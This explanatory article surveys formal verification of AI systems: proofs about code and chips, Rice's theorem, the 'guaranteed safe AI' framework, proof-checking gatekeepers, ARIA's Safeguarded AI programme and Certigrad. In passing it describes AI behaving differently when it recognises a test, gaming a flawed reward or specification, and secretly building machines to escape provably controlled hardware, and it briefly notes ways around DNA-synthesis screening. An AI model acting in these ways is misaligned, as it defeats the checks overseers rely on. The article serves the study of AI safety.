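# Formally verifying an AI system's own implementation, and the limits of proving learning systems correct

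## What a correctness proof covers, and what an AI system consists of

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that a program or circuit meets a requirement written in mathematical language. Engineers use it where a rare fault can do serious damage, such as in processor design, cryptographic protocols and operating-system kernels. For about twenty years, some writers on the risks of advanced AI have asked whether the same method could cover an AI system: the code that trains and runs it, the chips underneath, the numbers that training produces, and the changes it might make to itself. The answer differs a good deal from part to part. It also depends on what a successful proof establishes, which is narrower than the word "proof" suggests.

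### Proving a two-line program

Suppose a program has to put a number into its proper place in a list that already runs in ascending order. Write [] for the empty list and y::l for the list whose first element is y and whose remainder is l. The program is then:

```
insert x []     = [x]
insert x (y::l) = if x < y then x::y::l else y::(insert x l)
```

The second line compares the new number with the first element of the list. If the new number is smaller, it goes in front. Otherwise, the first element stays where it is and the program repeats the process on the rest of the list.

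A formal specification is a requirement written in a mathematical language precise enough for a machine to check a proof about it. For a function that inserts a number into a sorted list, the specification could be that, for every number x and every ascending list l, the list "insert x l" is ascending and contains exactly the elements of l plus one extra copy of x.

A tester who tries some lists and checks the results can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Even inserting one 64-bit number into a list that holds one other 64-bit number allows 2^128 different inputs. The course notes *Week 13* (2024) estimate that a machine trying a billion cases a second since the Big Bang would have covered about 2^88 of them, roughly one trillionth.

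The proof is by induction on the length of the list. It shows that the claim holds for the empty list, and that if it holds for lists of some length, it also holds for lists one element longer. For the empty list the result is [x], and a list of one element is always in order. Now suppose y::l is in ascending order and the claim holds for the shorter list l. If x < y, the result is x followed by y::l, which is in order because y::l is in order and x is smaller than y. If x is not smaller than y, the result is y followed by "insert x l". By assumption "insert x l" is in order, and its first element is either x or the first element of l, neither of which is smaller than y, so the whole list is in order. A similar check shows that every branch adds x exactly once and loses nothing.

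That argument covers lists of every length, including lists that nobody will ever try. But IEEE's *Formal verification* notes that the guarantee holds only within the assumptions of the formal model, which is one reason testing still has a role. The blog essay *How Does Formal Verification Affect Software Testing?* treats tests as the way engineers get a system working in the first place. Their weakness is that they can miss surprising behaviour that nobody knows how to trigger.

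### Proof assistants, solvers and the trusted base

A person can check the argument above by reading it, but proofs about real systems run to tens or hundreds of thousands of lines (*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, 2026). No reader can reliably check a proof that long, so people use proof assistants, which are programs such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. A person writes the proof, automation fills in what it can, and the software checks every step regardless of where it came from. *Building Verified Hardware and Verified Stacks in HOL* (Lööw, 2021) describes HOL4, another proof assistant, in the same way.

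A proof assistant's checker can be very small. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lecture 14*, attribute Lean's suitability for AI-assisted mathematics to its small trusted kernel, which checks untrusted proofs. The slides *x86 verification from scratch* describe a checker written in 730 lines of C. Finding a proof may take years of work or an enormous search, but checking it is mechanical and takes little effort. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, base a safety proposal on this asymmetry. Under their proposal, people could demand proofs from an AI system whose motives they do not trust, because a proof's validity does not depend on who wrote it.

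With an automatic solver, an engineer instead encodes the statement "some input exists for which the requirement fails" as a logical formula, and the solver searches for values that make the formula true. If it finds some, they show an input that triggers a bug. If it establishes that there are none, the requirement holds. Chip designers like this method because nobody has to devise a proof, but the search can grow exponentially with the size of the design.

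Either way, the proof has a trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to count but that people have to believe without proof. This typically includes the proof checker, often the compiler that translated the program into machine instructions, and usually the chip. If the compiler is faulty, a proof about "insert" as written above is no evidence that the machine instructions are correct.

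### From what people want to what the machine does

In slides for a 2019 workshop on beneficial AI, Kumar (2019), in *Verification / Security / Containment*, set out the whole chain:

```
what people want
      |    specification gap
formal specification
      |    proof
formal model of the implementation
      |    modelling gap
what the real system does
```

The proof connects the two middle items. The specification gap is the difference between what people want and what the formal specification requires. If the specification for "insert" required only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returned the empty list could be proved correct.

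The modelling gap is the difference between the formal model and the physical system that runs. The proof about "insert" treats lists as mathematical objects of any length, but a real machine runs out of memory. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a more troubling case. Someone might prove from a computer's circuit diagram that a program can never change memory cell 2. That proof is valid for ideal transistors, but in the rowhammer attack on real hardware, a program changes cells 1 and 3 rapidly and repeatedly, and the electromagnetic disturbance flips cell 2 even though nothing wrote to it.

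Engineers can narrow the modelling gap by proving more layers correct. Kumar's worked example is a sorting program that uses the same "insert" function. It starts from the requirement that the program take a list of words and return the same words in order. The later stages are functions written in logic, source code in the language CakeML, machine code, and the design of a small processor named Silver. A machine-checked theorem links each stage to the one before it, and chaining these theorems gives a single theorem relating the circuit to the original requirement. This removes the programmer's code, the compiler, the linker and the processor design from the trusted base, which still includes the tool that turns the circuit description into a configured chip, the external memory, and the requirement itself.

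End-to-end verification can also expose specification mistakes. An intermediate specification, such as the definition of what each machine instruction does, serves as an assumption in one proof and as a goal in another, so a mistake in it tends to make one of the two fail. *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* recommends end-to-end verification for this reason, although it requires proving more parts correct. The top-level requirement is not checked this way because no other proof uses it as an assumption.

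Another of Kumar's examples specifies a "box" around a question-answering AI whose task is to split a number n into two factors. On a random half of the runs, the box erases the answer and gives a reward if it was correct. On the other half, it prints the answer and gives no reward, so the AI gains nothing by writing answers that influence their readers. Kumar carried this specification of about ten lines down to a theorem about x86 machine code. However, the reward condition is p × q = n, and the formula as printed does not exclude the answer "1 and n". An AI could collect every reward without factoring anything, and the theorem would still be true. Kumar offered the box as a toy example, but a serious box could fail in the same way.

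### The parts of an AI system

The implementation of a present-day AI system has several parts, and they differ in where they come from.

| Part | What it does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Runs data through a neural network and adjusts the network's numbers to reduce error | People write it |
| Inference code | Runs the finished network on a user's input | People write it |
| Compilers and GPU kernels | Compilers translate source code into machine instructions; kernels are short routines that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics processors | People write them |
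| Chips | Execute the instructions | People design them, factories make them |
| Weights | Billions of numbers that determine what the network computes | Training produces them |
| Surrounding software | Passes the model's output to tools such as a web browser or a code runner, returns the results, applies filters and permissions | People write it |

People now often write this code by directing a coding model, but someone can still state what each part should do. A matrix-multiplication kernel must return the product of two matrices, up to a known rounding error. The surrounding software must never run a command outside a permitted set. These specifications are longer than the one for "insert" but of the same type.

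Engineers don't choose an AI system's weights one by one for a reason, so there is no design argument to turn into a proof. Once training stops, the weights define a fixed mathematical function, and tools exist that prove some properties of such functions. But a proof that the training code is correct would show only that the weights are what the training algorithm produces from the data. The claim that the resulting system behaves well is separate and much harder to state precisely.

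### Where the question came from

*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006) contains the best-known early argument for proof in this setting, which draws on chip design. Yudkowsky compared an AI that might make a mistake while rewriting its own code to engineers designing a chip with 155 million transistors. The engineers cannot patch the chip afterwards, so they use formal proofs that humans guide and machines check. Machine checking makes a proof of ten billion steps as reliable as a proof of ten. A human checker who missed one step in a million would miss about ten thousand steps in the longer proof. Yudkowsky conceded that the theorem provers of the time could not find such proofs on their own, because the search space grows exponentially. He suggested that an advanced AI might combine the engineers' inventiveness with the checker's accuracy,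 and so keep its goals stable through a long series of changes to itself.

The point about length is right because, as the later *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* explains, a proof is as strong as its axioms, and its steps do not each add an independent chance of failure. The analogy is weaker for the specification. Chip designers know what a multiplier has to compute, but nobody has a comparable specification for "goals". The companion site to Yudkowsky's later book answers "No" to the question of whether its authors want provably safe AI, on the ground that a proof about real-world behaviour is probably impossible even in principle.

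The question entered a mainstream research agenda in 2015 with *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), which first appeared in *AI Magazine* that year and accompanied an open letter with over 8,000 signatures. It called for a verified substrate, meaning proved low-level software and hardware for AI systems to run on, and for verification of the agent designs themselves. For the substrate, it pointed to seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote that a theorem about an agent has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Such a theorem can mislead because φ is false in the world or because ψ is the wrong requirement. Their example of a bad ψ is requiring a robot vacuum cleaner to collect as much dirt as possible, which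 leads it to empty its container and collect the same dirt again.

The request for a verified substrate fits today's AI systems better than the request for verified agent designs. For agent designs, Russell and colleagues envisioned systems with separate modules, such as a predictive model, a utility function that ranks outcomes, and a policy that picks actions. Engineers could prove each module correct and combine the results. Today's large models are mostly not divided into such modules. Whatever serves as their world model or preferences is somewhere in the weights, without a defined boundary or interface that a theorem could refer to.

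### What Rice's theorem rules out

A common objection to formally verifying AI systems is that it is mathematically impossible. The objection starts from the halting problem, which is to decide, given any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can do this in every case. If one could, someone could write a program C that takes the text of a program, uses the algorithm to find out whether that program stops when run on its own text, and then does the opposite. Run on its own text, C would stop exactly if it does not stop, which is a contradiction.

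Rice's theorem extends this to nearly every question about behaviour. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. Suppose, for example, that a tool could tell whether any given program ever produces a forbidden output. Given a program A and an input i, write a new program that runs A on i with its output suppressed, then produces the forbidden output. The new program is unsafe exactly if A stops on i, so the tool would solve the halting problem. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply the theorem to AI alignment in this way.

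Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes an earlier paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, arguing that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether traits such as being contained or being moral are decidable. Even on its widest reading, the theorem concerns only whether a single method can work for all programs. A particular program may still have a proof, as "insert" does. It was written so that each repetition works on a shorter list, which makes it obvious that the program stops and allows a proof by induction. In practice, engineers use verification tools that sometimes return "don't know", or they accept only programs that come with a proof or keep to a restricted form. Melo and colleagues similarly argue that starting from a finite set of operations proven to have a property, and combining them in ways that preserve it, yields infinitely many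 systems with that property.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) goes much further, arguing that no algorithm can certify a general AI's safety because such an AI must be able to run arbitrary programs. The paper adds that limiting the AI to finite hardware does not help, because by Trakhtenbrot's theorem no procedure can list all the statements that are true in every finite structure. The theorems are sound, but they too are about whole classes, so they do not rule out certifying a particular system. The preprint accepts that a fixed system could still be verified at one instant, though this might take prohibitive resources. Its claim of impossibility therefore depends on what the system becomes after it modifies itself.

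Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what can be proved even about a single program. Any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. For example, a program that searches for a contradiction in those axioms will run forever if they are consistent, but the axioms cannot prove that it will. Omohundro's claim that a system which actually guarantees a safety property has a formal proof of it is therefore slightly too strong as logic. It is still a reasonable assumption in engineering, because people who build a system to be safe normally have a reason why it is, and a proof is that reason written out in full.

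Whether an AI system is guaranteed to stop depends on where one draws its boundary. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, point out that a single pass through an ordinary neural network is a fixed amount of arithmetic and always stops. If its inputs are L bits long, one could in principle check all 2^L of them. A language model that writes until it produces an end marker has no guarantee of stopping, so deployed systems impose a maximum length. An agent that keeps calling the model in an outer loop has no guarantee either, unless someone limits that loop as well. For systems that do stop, Melo and colleagues propose a filter that runs a judge function on each output and replaces whatever it rejects with a harmless default. It is then easy to prove that every output passes the judge. However, the proof covers only single outputs,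 and an agent acts through long sequences of them. Someone must also define the judge, which Melo and colleagues call the main difficulty.

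## Choosing what to prove, from the code to effects in the world

A team that wants to verify an AI system must first choose what to prove, and the possible claims differ greatly in how much of the world they cover. Suppose a company uses a language-model agent to read and pay incoming invoices. The table lists five claims that someone might try to prove about the agent, starting with the least ambitious.

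| Claim | Roughly stated | What someone has to formalise |
|---|---|---|
| The code has no memory errors | Every read and write falls inside memory that the program has reserved | The meaning of each instruction in the programming language |
| The code implements the stated algorithm | code(x) and algorithm(x) differ by at most δ, for every input x | The algorithm as mathematics, and the rules of computer arithmetic |
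| The network's output stays within bounds | f(x) is in Y, for every x in X | The trained network f, the relevant inputs X and the allowed outputs Y |
| The agent acts correctly given what it knows | action(e) is in A(e), for every body of evidence e | What the evidence e supports, and which actions A(e) are right in its light |
| The agent's actions cause no harm | The probability of harm is at most ε | How the world responds to each action, and what counts as harm |

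Memory errors are worth excluding because attackers use them to take over machines. The requirement is the same for every program, so engineers can write it without considering how an agent should handle invoices. For the same reason, an agent that paid every fraudulent invoice could still meet it. A proof that the code implements the algorithm would also still hold if someone replaced the trained weights with random numbers.

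Bounds on the output, such as never proposing to pay more than the invoice total, do depend on the weights. This bound is easy to state when the total arrives as a number. When it arrives as a scanned page, X has to be something like "every scan of an invoice for £400", and nobody can define that set in terms of pixels. It is easier to add a line of ordinary code after the network to block any payment above the amount on the company's own purchase order. The proof is then about that line and holds whatever the network proposes.

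An agent acts correctly given what it knows if, for example, it pays exactly when the documents support the conclusion that the goods arrived and the bank account belongs to the supplier. Under this claim, the agent still acts correctly if a good enough forgery leads it to pay a thief. The harm claim rules out that payment, so proving the harm claim requires a mathematical model of forgers, banks and suppliers as well as of the agent.

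A proof of a later claim will usually depend on the earlier ones, because an attacker who exploits a memory error can make the agent pay anybody. The later claims do not logically imply the earlier ones, however, since a memory error might never hurt anyone.

### System, environment and property

Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry give a general form for such claims in *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2022). A verification problem takes a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ that S should have when it runs in E. The output is either a proof or a counterexample, which is a run of S in E that violates Φ. For the memory claim, E can allow any input, but for the harm claim it has to include much of the economy.

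Φ is particularly hard to write for machine learning. Engineers train a network to recognise pedestrians because nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show one. Such a definition would itself be a pedestrian detector, so no training would be needed. "The network recognises pedestrians correctly" therefore has no formal specification. A set of labelled photographs gives examples of right answers, but no rule for other photographs.

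Engineers can avoid this problem by stating a requirement for the whole car and none for the detector, an approach that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) takes from Seshia and colleagues. "The car never hits a pedestrian" is a statement about positions and speeds, which have clean definitions. Requirements on the parts then follow from it. A car travelling at 15 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 metres to stop. If every pedestrian in E stands still and comes into view at least 30 metres ahead, the car has at least 11.25 metres to spare, so the detector must report the pedestrian within 11.25/15 = 0.75 seconds. Seshia's group has proposed techniques for inferring such contracts between components automatically, because some components have no specification of their own.

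The proof about the car does not show that the detector meets its contract. In E, a pedestrian is an object with a position, but the camera delivers pixels, and no theorem connects the two. An engineer can measure on test drives how often the detector is late, or add a mathematical model of the camera to E and hope that it is accurate. Either way, the proof depends on an empirical assumption. It is still better than no proof, because the engineers now know that 0.75 seconds is the number to test.

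### Proving what the system tries to do

Proving that an agent acts correctly given what it knows is attractive because the theorem can leave out most of the environment. Yudkowsky proposed a version of this, in which we prove what the AI is trying to do and give up on proving the results of its actions. For example, the programmers of a strong chess program cannot foresee its moves, or they would play as well as it does, and they cannot prove that it will beat a given opponent. But they can prove that it always plays the move its search ranks highest, and that the ranking puts checkmate at the top.

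For a general agent, the textbook version is that, given evidence e, the agent picks the action a with the largest value of

Σ P(o | a, e) · U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P is the agent's estimate of how likely each outcome is, and U is a score for how good it is. A program that computes this sum for each action on a list and returns the best one is a few lines long. Proving it correct is not much harder than proving "insert".

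The theorem holds for every P and every U, so the difficulty lies in choosing them well. If U rewards the wrong thing, the agent provably tries to do the wrong thing. If P is badly wrong, the agent does damage while trying to help, even though the proof is correct. Anyone relying on the theorem for reassurance has to establish separately that U is a good specification and that P is a reasonable way to learn about the world.

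Today's large models have no separate P or U for a theorem to refer to. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem using the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world, so they consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. Verifying that would require a reliable way to identify the network's beliefs, which they say is difficult for black-box models. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about whether it occurred in some cases. Proving what a system tries to do is therefore better suited to systems designed with an explicit P and U.

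### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Seshia himself, argue for proving the strongest claim directly, because tests support only weak conclusions about a capable system. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure probably deserves some trust, but only on roads like those it drove on. If human drivers learn to drive more aggressively around autonomous cars, the record no longer applies. A system that can recognise a test may also behave differently during one.

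They call a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a world model, which describes mathematically what would happen as a result of each output;
- a verifier, which produces a proof or a probability bound showing that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

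The world model turns a claim about the system's outputs into a claim about their effects in the world. It has to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, and where it cannot predict exactly, it should overestimate the danger. It doesn't have to model everything, so a thermostat's model can leave out international trade.

People are the hard part of most world models. An accurate simulation of human behaviour would itself be a human-level AI, and probably an unreadable one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a person by a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and requiring the specification to hold for every behaviour in the set. In the invoice example, the model of a supplier could be "may send any document". Such a model is safe and easy to audit, but the verifier can approve fewer actions as the set of behaviours grows.

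Unlike the ordinary reward functions that developers use to train AI systems, the specification can refer to what would have happened otherwise, or to the order of events. It must also be possible to satisfy completely, so that the system has no reason to keep optimising. The main danger is that engineers will specify a measurable proxy for what they care about. The proxy may track harm well in ordinary situations but stop doing so once a capable system optimises against it, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

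Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to each component by how much safety it would give if it worked. The numbers below are their levels.

| Component | Weak | Intermediate | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained black-box simulator (1) | Causal models that human experts have fully audited (3) | Models proved to be faithful abstractions of physical law (4); no model, because the specification holds in every possible world (5) |
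| Specification | The intuitions of a pool of human judges (1) | Hand-written rules for limited properties (3) | Everything that people might want, in all contexts (7) |
| Verifier | Ad hoc testing (1) | Automated search for inputs that cause failure (4 and 5) | A proven upper bound on the probability of failure (9), with a proof that people can read (10) |

Anyone judging a claim of "guaranteed safety" should check its level on all three scales, since a flawless proof about a black-box simulator is only as reliable as the simulator. The definition is also looser than the name suggests, because it admits asymptotic guarantees, where an estimate of the risk would converge to the right value given unlimited computing time. Such a guarantee need not bound the error at the time someone has to make a decision. For strong guarantees, "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls for a verifier at level 8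 or above, and level 8 requires at least a formula for how much of the system's behaviour the search has yet to cover.

### A small checker in front of a large model

In most of these designs, the verifier examines what the AI model produces and does not have to examine its weights. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the late 1990s. A program arrives with a proof that it meets the receiver's requirements, and the receiving machine checks the proof before running the program. Necula applied the technique to modest properties such as type safety, which means a program never treats one kind of data as another.

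With an AI model as the untrusted author, the procedure has three steps:

1. The model proposes an action a and a proof p.
2. A checker tests whether p is a valid proof that a satisfies the specification Φ in the world model W.
3. If the proof is valid, the surrounding software carries out a. Otherwise it does something that engineers have already proved acceptable, such as nothing.

The theorem for the whole system is that every action it carries out either satisfies Φ in W or is the default. Its trusted base contains the checker, the surrounding software, the hardware, W and Φ, but not the model. Melo and colleagues' filter is similar, but its judge function must determine whether an output is acceptable without help from the model, while this checker only has to check the model's argument.

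In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro extend the idea from programs to physical devices such as drones, graphics processors and factories. Their "provable contract" is secure hardware that checks a proof before it lets a device act. Meta-contracts govern who may change the contracts, for example by requiring a vote. The base layer is hardware that will not run any program lacking a proof, and they want governments to require it for all sufficiently powerful machines.

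A system can satisfy the theorem and still be useless, as a checker that rejects everything does. Some systems also can't safely fall back on doing nothing. A car at motorway speed needs a backup controller that can bring it to a safe stop, and somebody has to verify that controller too. Dalrymple and colleagues add a monitor that compares events with W's predictions and hands over to the backup when the two diverge. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period at a time, so that each proof covers a shorter period.

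A less obvious weakness is that the model chooses which proofs to offer. If Φ wrongly allows some actions, a model that proposes actions at random will seldom pick one of them, but a capable model searching for high-scoring actions may quickly find one and offer a valid proof for it. The checker protects very well against bad arguments, but it doesn't protect against errors in Φ or W.

### Three statements about a DNA synthesiser

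Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate their scheme with a bioterrorism scenario. A group asks an AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make the DNA, and spreads the result with drones. Provable infrastructure is supposed to stop the attack at every stage, and at one stage DNA synthesis machines refuse to operate without a proof of safety. The question is what that proof would be a proof of. Write s for a DNA sequence, which is a string of the letters A, C, G and T. There are at least three candidates:

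- Statement A: if the machine makes s, then the checker has accepted s.
- Statement B: if the checker has accepted s, then no stretch of 50 letters in s appears in a given list of dangerous sequences.
- Statement C: if the checker has accepted s, then the probability that s leads to harm to human health is at most ε.

Statement A concerns the machine's software and electronics, and it resembles what engineers have already proved about other devices. Statement B concerns a string-searching program whose specification fits on one line and involves no biology. Together they give a machine that provably cannot make anything containing a listed stretch. Dalrymple and colleagues list building synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens as a task that needs no complex specification.

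An attacker can get around B without breaking the proof. DNA can encode each building block of a protein in about three ways on average, so a protein with 100 of them has roughly 3^100, or 10^47, possible DNA sequences, and the list will contain very few of them. The designers could compare proteins instead of DNA, which would still be a comparison of strings. The attacker could then look for an unlisted protein that does the same damage, or order harmless-looking pieces from two suppliers and join them.

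Only Statement C closes these routes, and it needs a world model. In their worked example, Dalrymple and colleagues describe that model as the relationship between molecular structures and pathology, which nobody has. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that Tegmark and Omohundro are asking for about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He has experience in the field he is criticising, as he maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests Python programs on automatically generated inputs. He notes that biologists do not know what all of human DNA does and keep finding unexplained RNA structures in the gut, and that the calculations would require quantum chemistry at a scale far beyond what anyone can do.

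He is right about C, but his objection does not apply to A or B. He still reads *Provably safe systems* fairly, because Tegmark and Omohundro write that design AIs would release only designs that are provably safe for humans. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of his point in a footnote, where they note that even a perfect theory of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, since that depends on facts about human cells that scientists have to infer from data.

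### Where the critics and the defenders disagree

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small language model has a few billion weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. A proof that treats computer arithmetic as exact would describe a different system from the one that runs. Most designs for guaranteed safe AI avoid this problem by checking outputs, and Dalrymple and colleagues say explicitly that the core system may remain uninterpretable. The objection still applies to a controller that must react within milliseconds. It has no time to produce a proof for each action, so someone must prove the network itself safe in advance.

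Tegmark and Omohundro would rather replace the network, and they expect that powerful deployed systems will generally not be neural networks. Networks learn well because a small change in the weights makes a small, calculable change in the error. They argue that this advantage matters only during training, so ordinary code could take over afterwards with no loss of performance. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool turned it into Python code, and his group then proved, in the verification language Dafny, that the code adds any numbers correctly, not only those in the training data.

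Tegmark calls the addition result a toy example. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that hand-written or extracted software will ever match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. The addition result gives him little reason to change his mind, because addition has a short, exact definition and, so far as anyone knows, recognising a pedestrian does not. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that an AI might need human-level intelligence before it could write out what it knows as code, and that by then it might be too late. They hope that a different AI with full access to the network's weights could do this sooner.

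The central dispute is over the world model. Hatfield-Dodds thinks the framework moves the problem without solving it, because someone now has to convince him that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, listing what could go wrong and asking why each failure would or would not happen. Dalrymple and colleagues have three answers.

A model of the world can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a million, this guarantee falls to about 37 per cent after a million steps. To keep it at 99.9 per cent over the same number of steps, ε has to be about one in a billion, and it is hard to see how anyone would establish such a figure for a model that includes people.

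Another answer is that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, so a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. I doubt this is enough. The AI's model may be one that no human can audit, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note a possible trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. A guarantee also has to cover every plan, whereas an attacker only needs to predict one that works.

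Their remaining answer is that any safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right to me, and it is a good reason to build world models where they are small enough to review. But it does not show that we should trust a guarantee based on a very large world model more than a careful threat model.

In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Omohundro replied that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together form a complete theory of everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers already work with formal models of fluids, materials and circuits.

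Omohundro's reply may well be true of the fundamental laws, but Dickson's difficulty is with the approximations that engineers use in practice. Engineers choose these to suit the case and adjust them to experiments, rather than deriving the behaviour of a pump from particle physics. A proof that relied on the approximations would be subject to whatever errors they contain. The reply also does not address the missing data.

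A program's effects can be hard to verify even when they are confined to other software. A proof can show that a program never drives two motors in opposite directions, but it is much harder to show that no series of harmless-looking requests from the program will trigger an unknown flaw in another party's database server. The specification would have to describe every server the program might reach, including flaws that nobody has found.

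When critics pressed him on this, Omohundro described a narrower aim. He wants to protect infrastructure from attack by AI systems, using software that has no security holes and hardware that leaks no secrets, and he expects AI to make the necessary proofs easy to produce. These properties belong near the top of the table at the start of this section, with claims about what a designed system does, and the objections about biology and human behaviour mostly don't apply to them.

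Hatfield-Dodds supports this kind of work but denies that it can replace making AI systems themselves safe. Even if developers release only verified tools and no autonomous agents, somebody will ask a tool which action would be best, request the answer as robot commands, and run the process in a loop. Tegmark and Omohundro can answer that their hardware would not run a loop without a proof. But that protection would extend only as far as the hardware had spread, and an AI that secretly built its own machines would escape it. Omohundro grants that this could be a huge problem. His intended end state requires every AI to operate under a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the period before that to be the most dangerous.

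### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed these ideas with £59 million. Dalrymple directed its Safeguarded AI programme when it began in 2024. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, its revised thesis of May 2026, that the programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to use that demonstration to help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verifying "gatekeeper", the small checker described above on an international scale.

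The plan had three strands. The first would create the languages and software for writing world models, specifications and proofs. The second would give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning. The third would test the gatekeeper in real industries. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) announced nine research teams for this third strand, two led from Oxford.

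ARIA dropped the machine-learning strand first. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities he had meant to fund, and that he would more likely than not have picked none of the applicants. ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed and moved the £18 million to the tools. Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control as a possible demonstration.

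ARIA then dropped the planned second round of industrial applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the industrial projects were meant to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than the general-purpose chat interface. This made sense while it was possible that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, but ARIA thinks the progress of frontier models has ruled that out. Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, also thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper is less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

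ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) call for cybersecurity proposals followed on 20 May 2026. The essay *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes £20 million in funding for work in eight-week sprints, so that teams could keep adjusting their targets as AI improved. ARIA has since given £22 million to eight projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. In terms of the five claims, the programme set out to prove things about effects in the world but is spending its new money mainly on proofs about software and hardware.

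Results are harder to find than changes of plan, partly because the programme runs until the end of 2027. The June 2026 version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 theory projects, which together are meant to produce a roughly dissertation-length definition of the languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* listed a budget of £14.2 million for the teams that turn the theory into usable software, with a decision after twelve months on whether to continue.

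The most concrete outcome ARIA describes comes from one of the original industrial projects, on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 industry people, built a library of mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified the most promising uses for guaranteed AI. It is now working with companies to build and test systems based on them. In Dalrymple and colleagues' framework, this is progress on the world model, but the project has not yet produced a guarantee about a working AI system.

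## Proving the training and inference software correct

Proving that a program implements its stated algorithm requires no model of the outside world and no knowledge of what the network has learned. This makes such a proof realistic for the code that trains and runs an AI system, once someone has specified the algorithm mathematically.

Training adjusts the weights in many small steps. Write θ_t for the weights after t steps. The simplest rule is:

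```
θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η · g_t
```

Here g_t is the gradient, a list with one number for each weight, which gives how fast the network's error rises as that weight increases. The step size η is a small positive number, so the subtraction moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. A correctness theorem for a training program is then:

```
for all starting weights θ_0, data D and random seeds r:
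    train(θ_0, D, r) = θ_T
```

where θ_T is what the rule gives after T steps. The theorem for inference code has the same form. For all weights θ and inputs x, run(θ, x) equals f_θ(x), the network's output according to its textbook formula.

### Certigrad and the gradient theorem

Most of the difficulty lies in computing g_t. Mistakes there are easy to make and hard to notice, because noisy data or a poor choice of model produces the same symptoms. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) cites a report that a model's error kept growing in the middle of training with Theano, then a well-known machine-learning library. The developers ran experiments and compared other systems before they agreed that Theano was probably at fault, and they had still not found the cause.

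Selsam and colleagues wrote a training system called Certigrad inside the proof assistant Lean. A small exercise in the paper shows how this exposes errors. A programmer needs the derivative of log(1 + e^x) and types 1/(1 + e^x), which is wrong. A test at x = 0 would pass, because the right and wrong formulas both give 1/2 there. In Lean, the attempted proof gets stuck at

```
1/(1 + e^x) = e^x/(1 + e^x)
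```

which is false for every other x. The right-hand side is the formula that the programmer should have typed.

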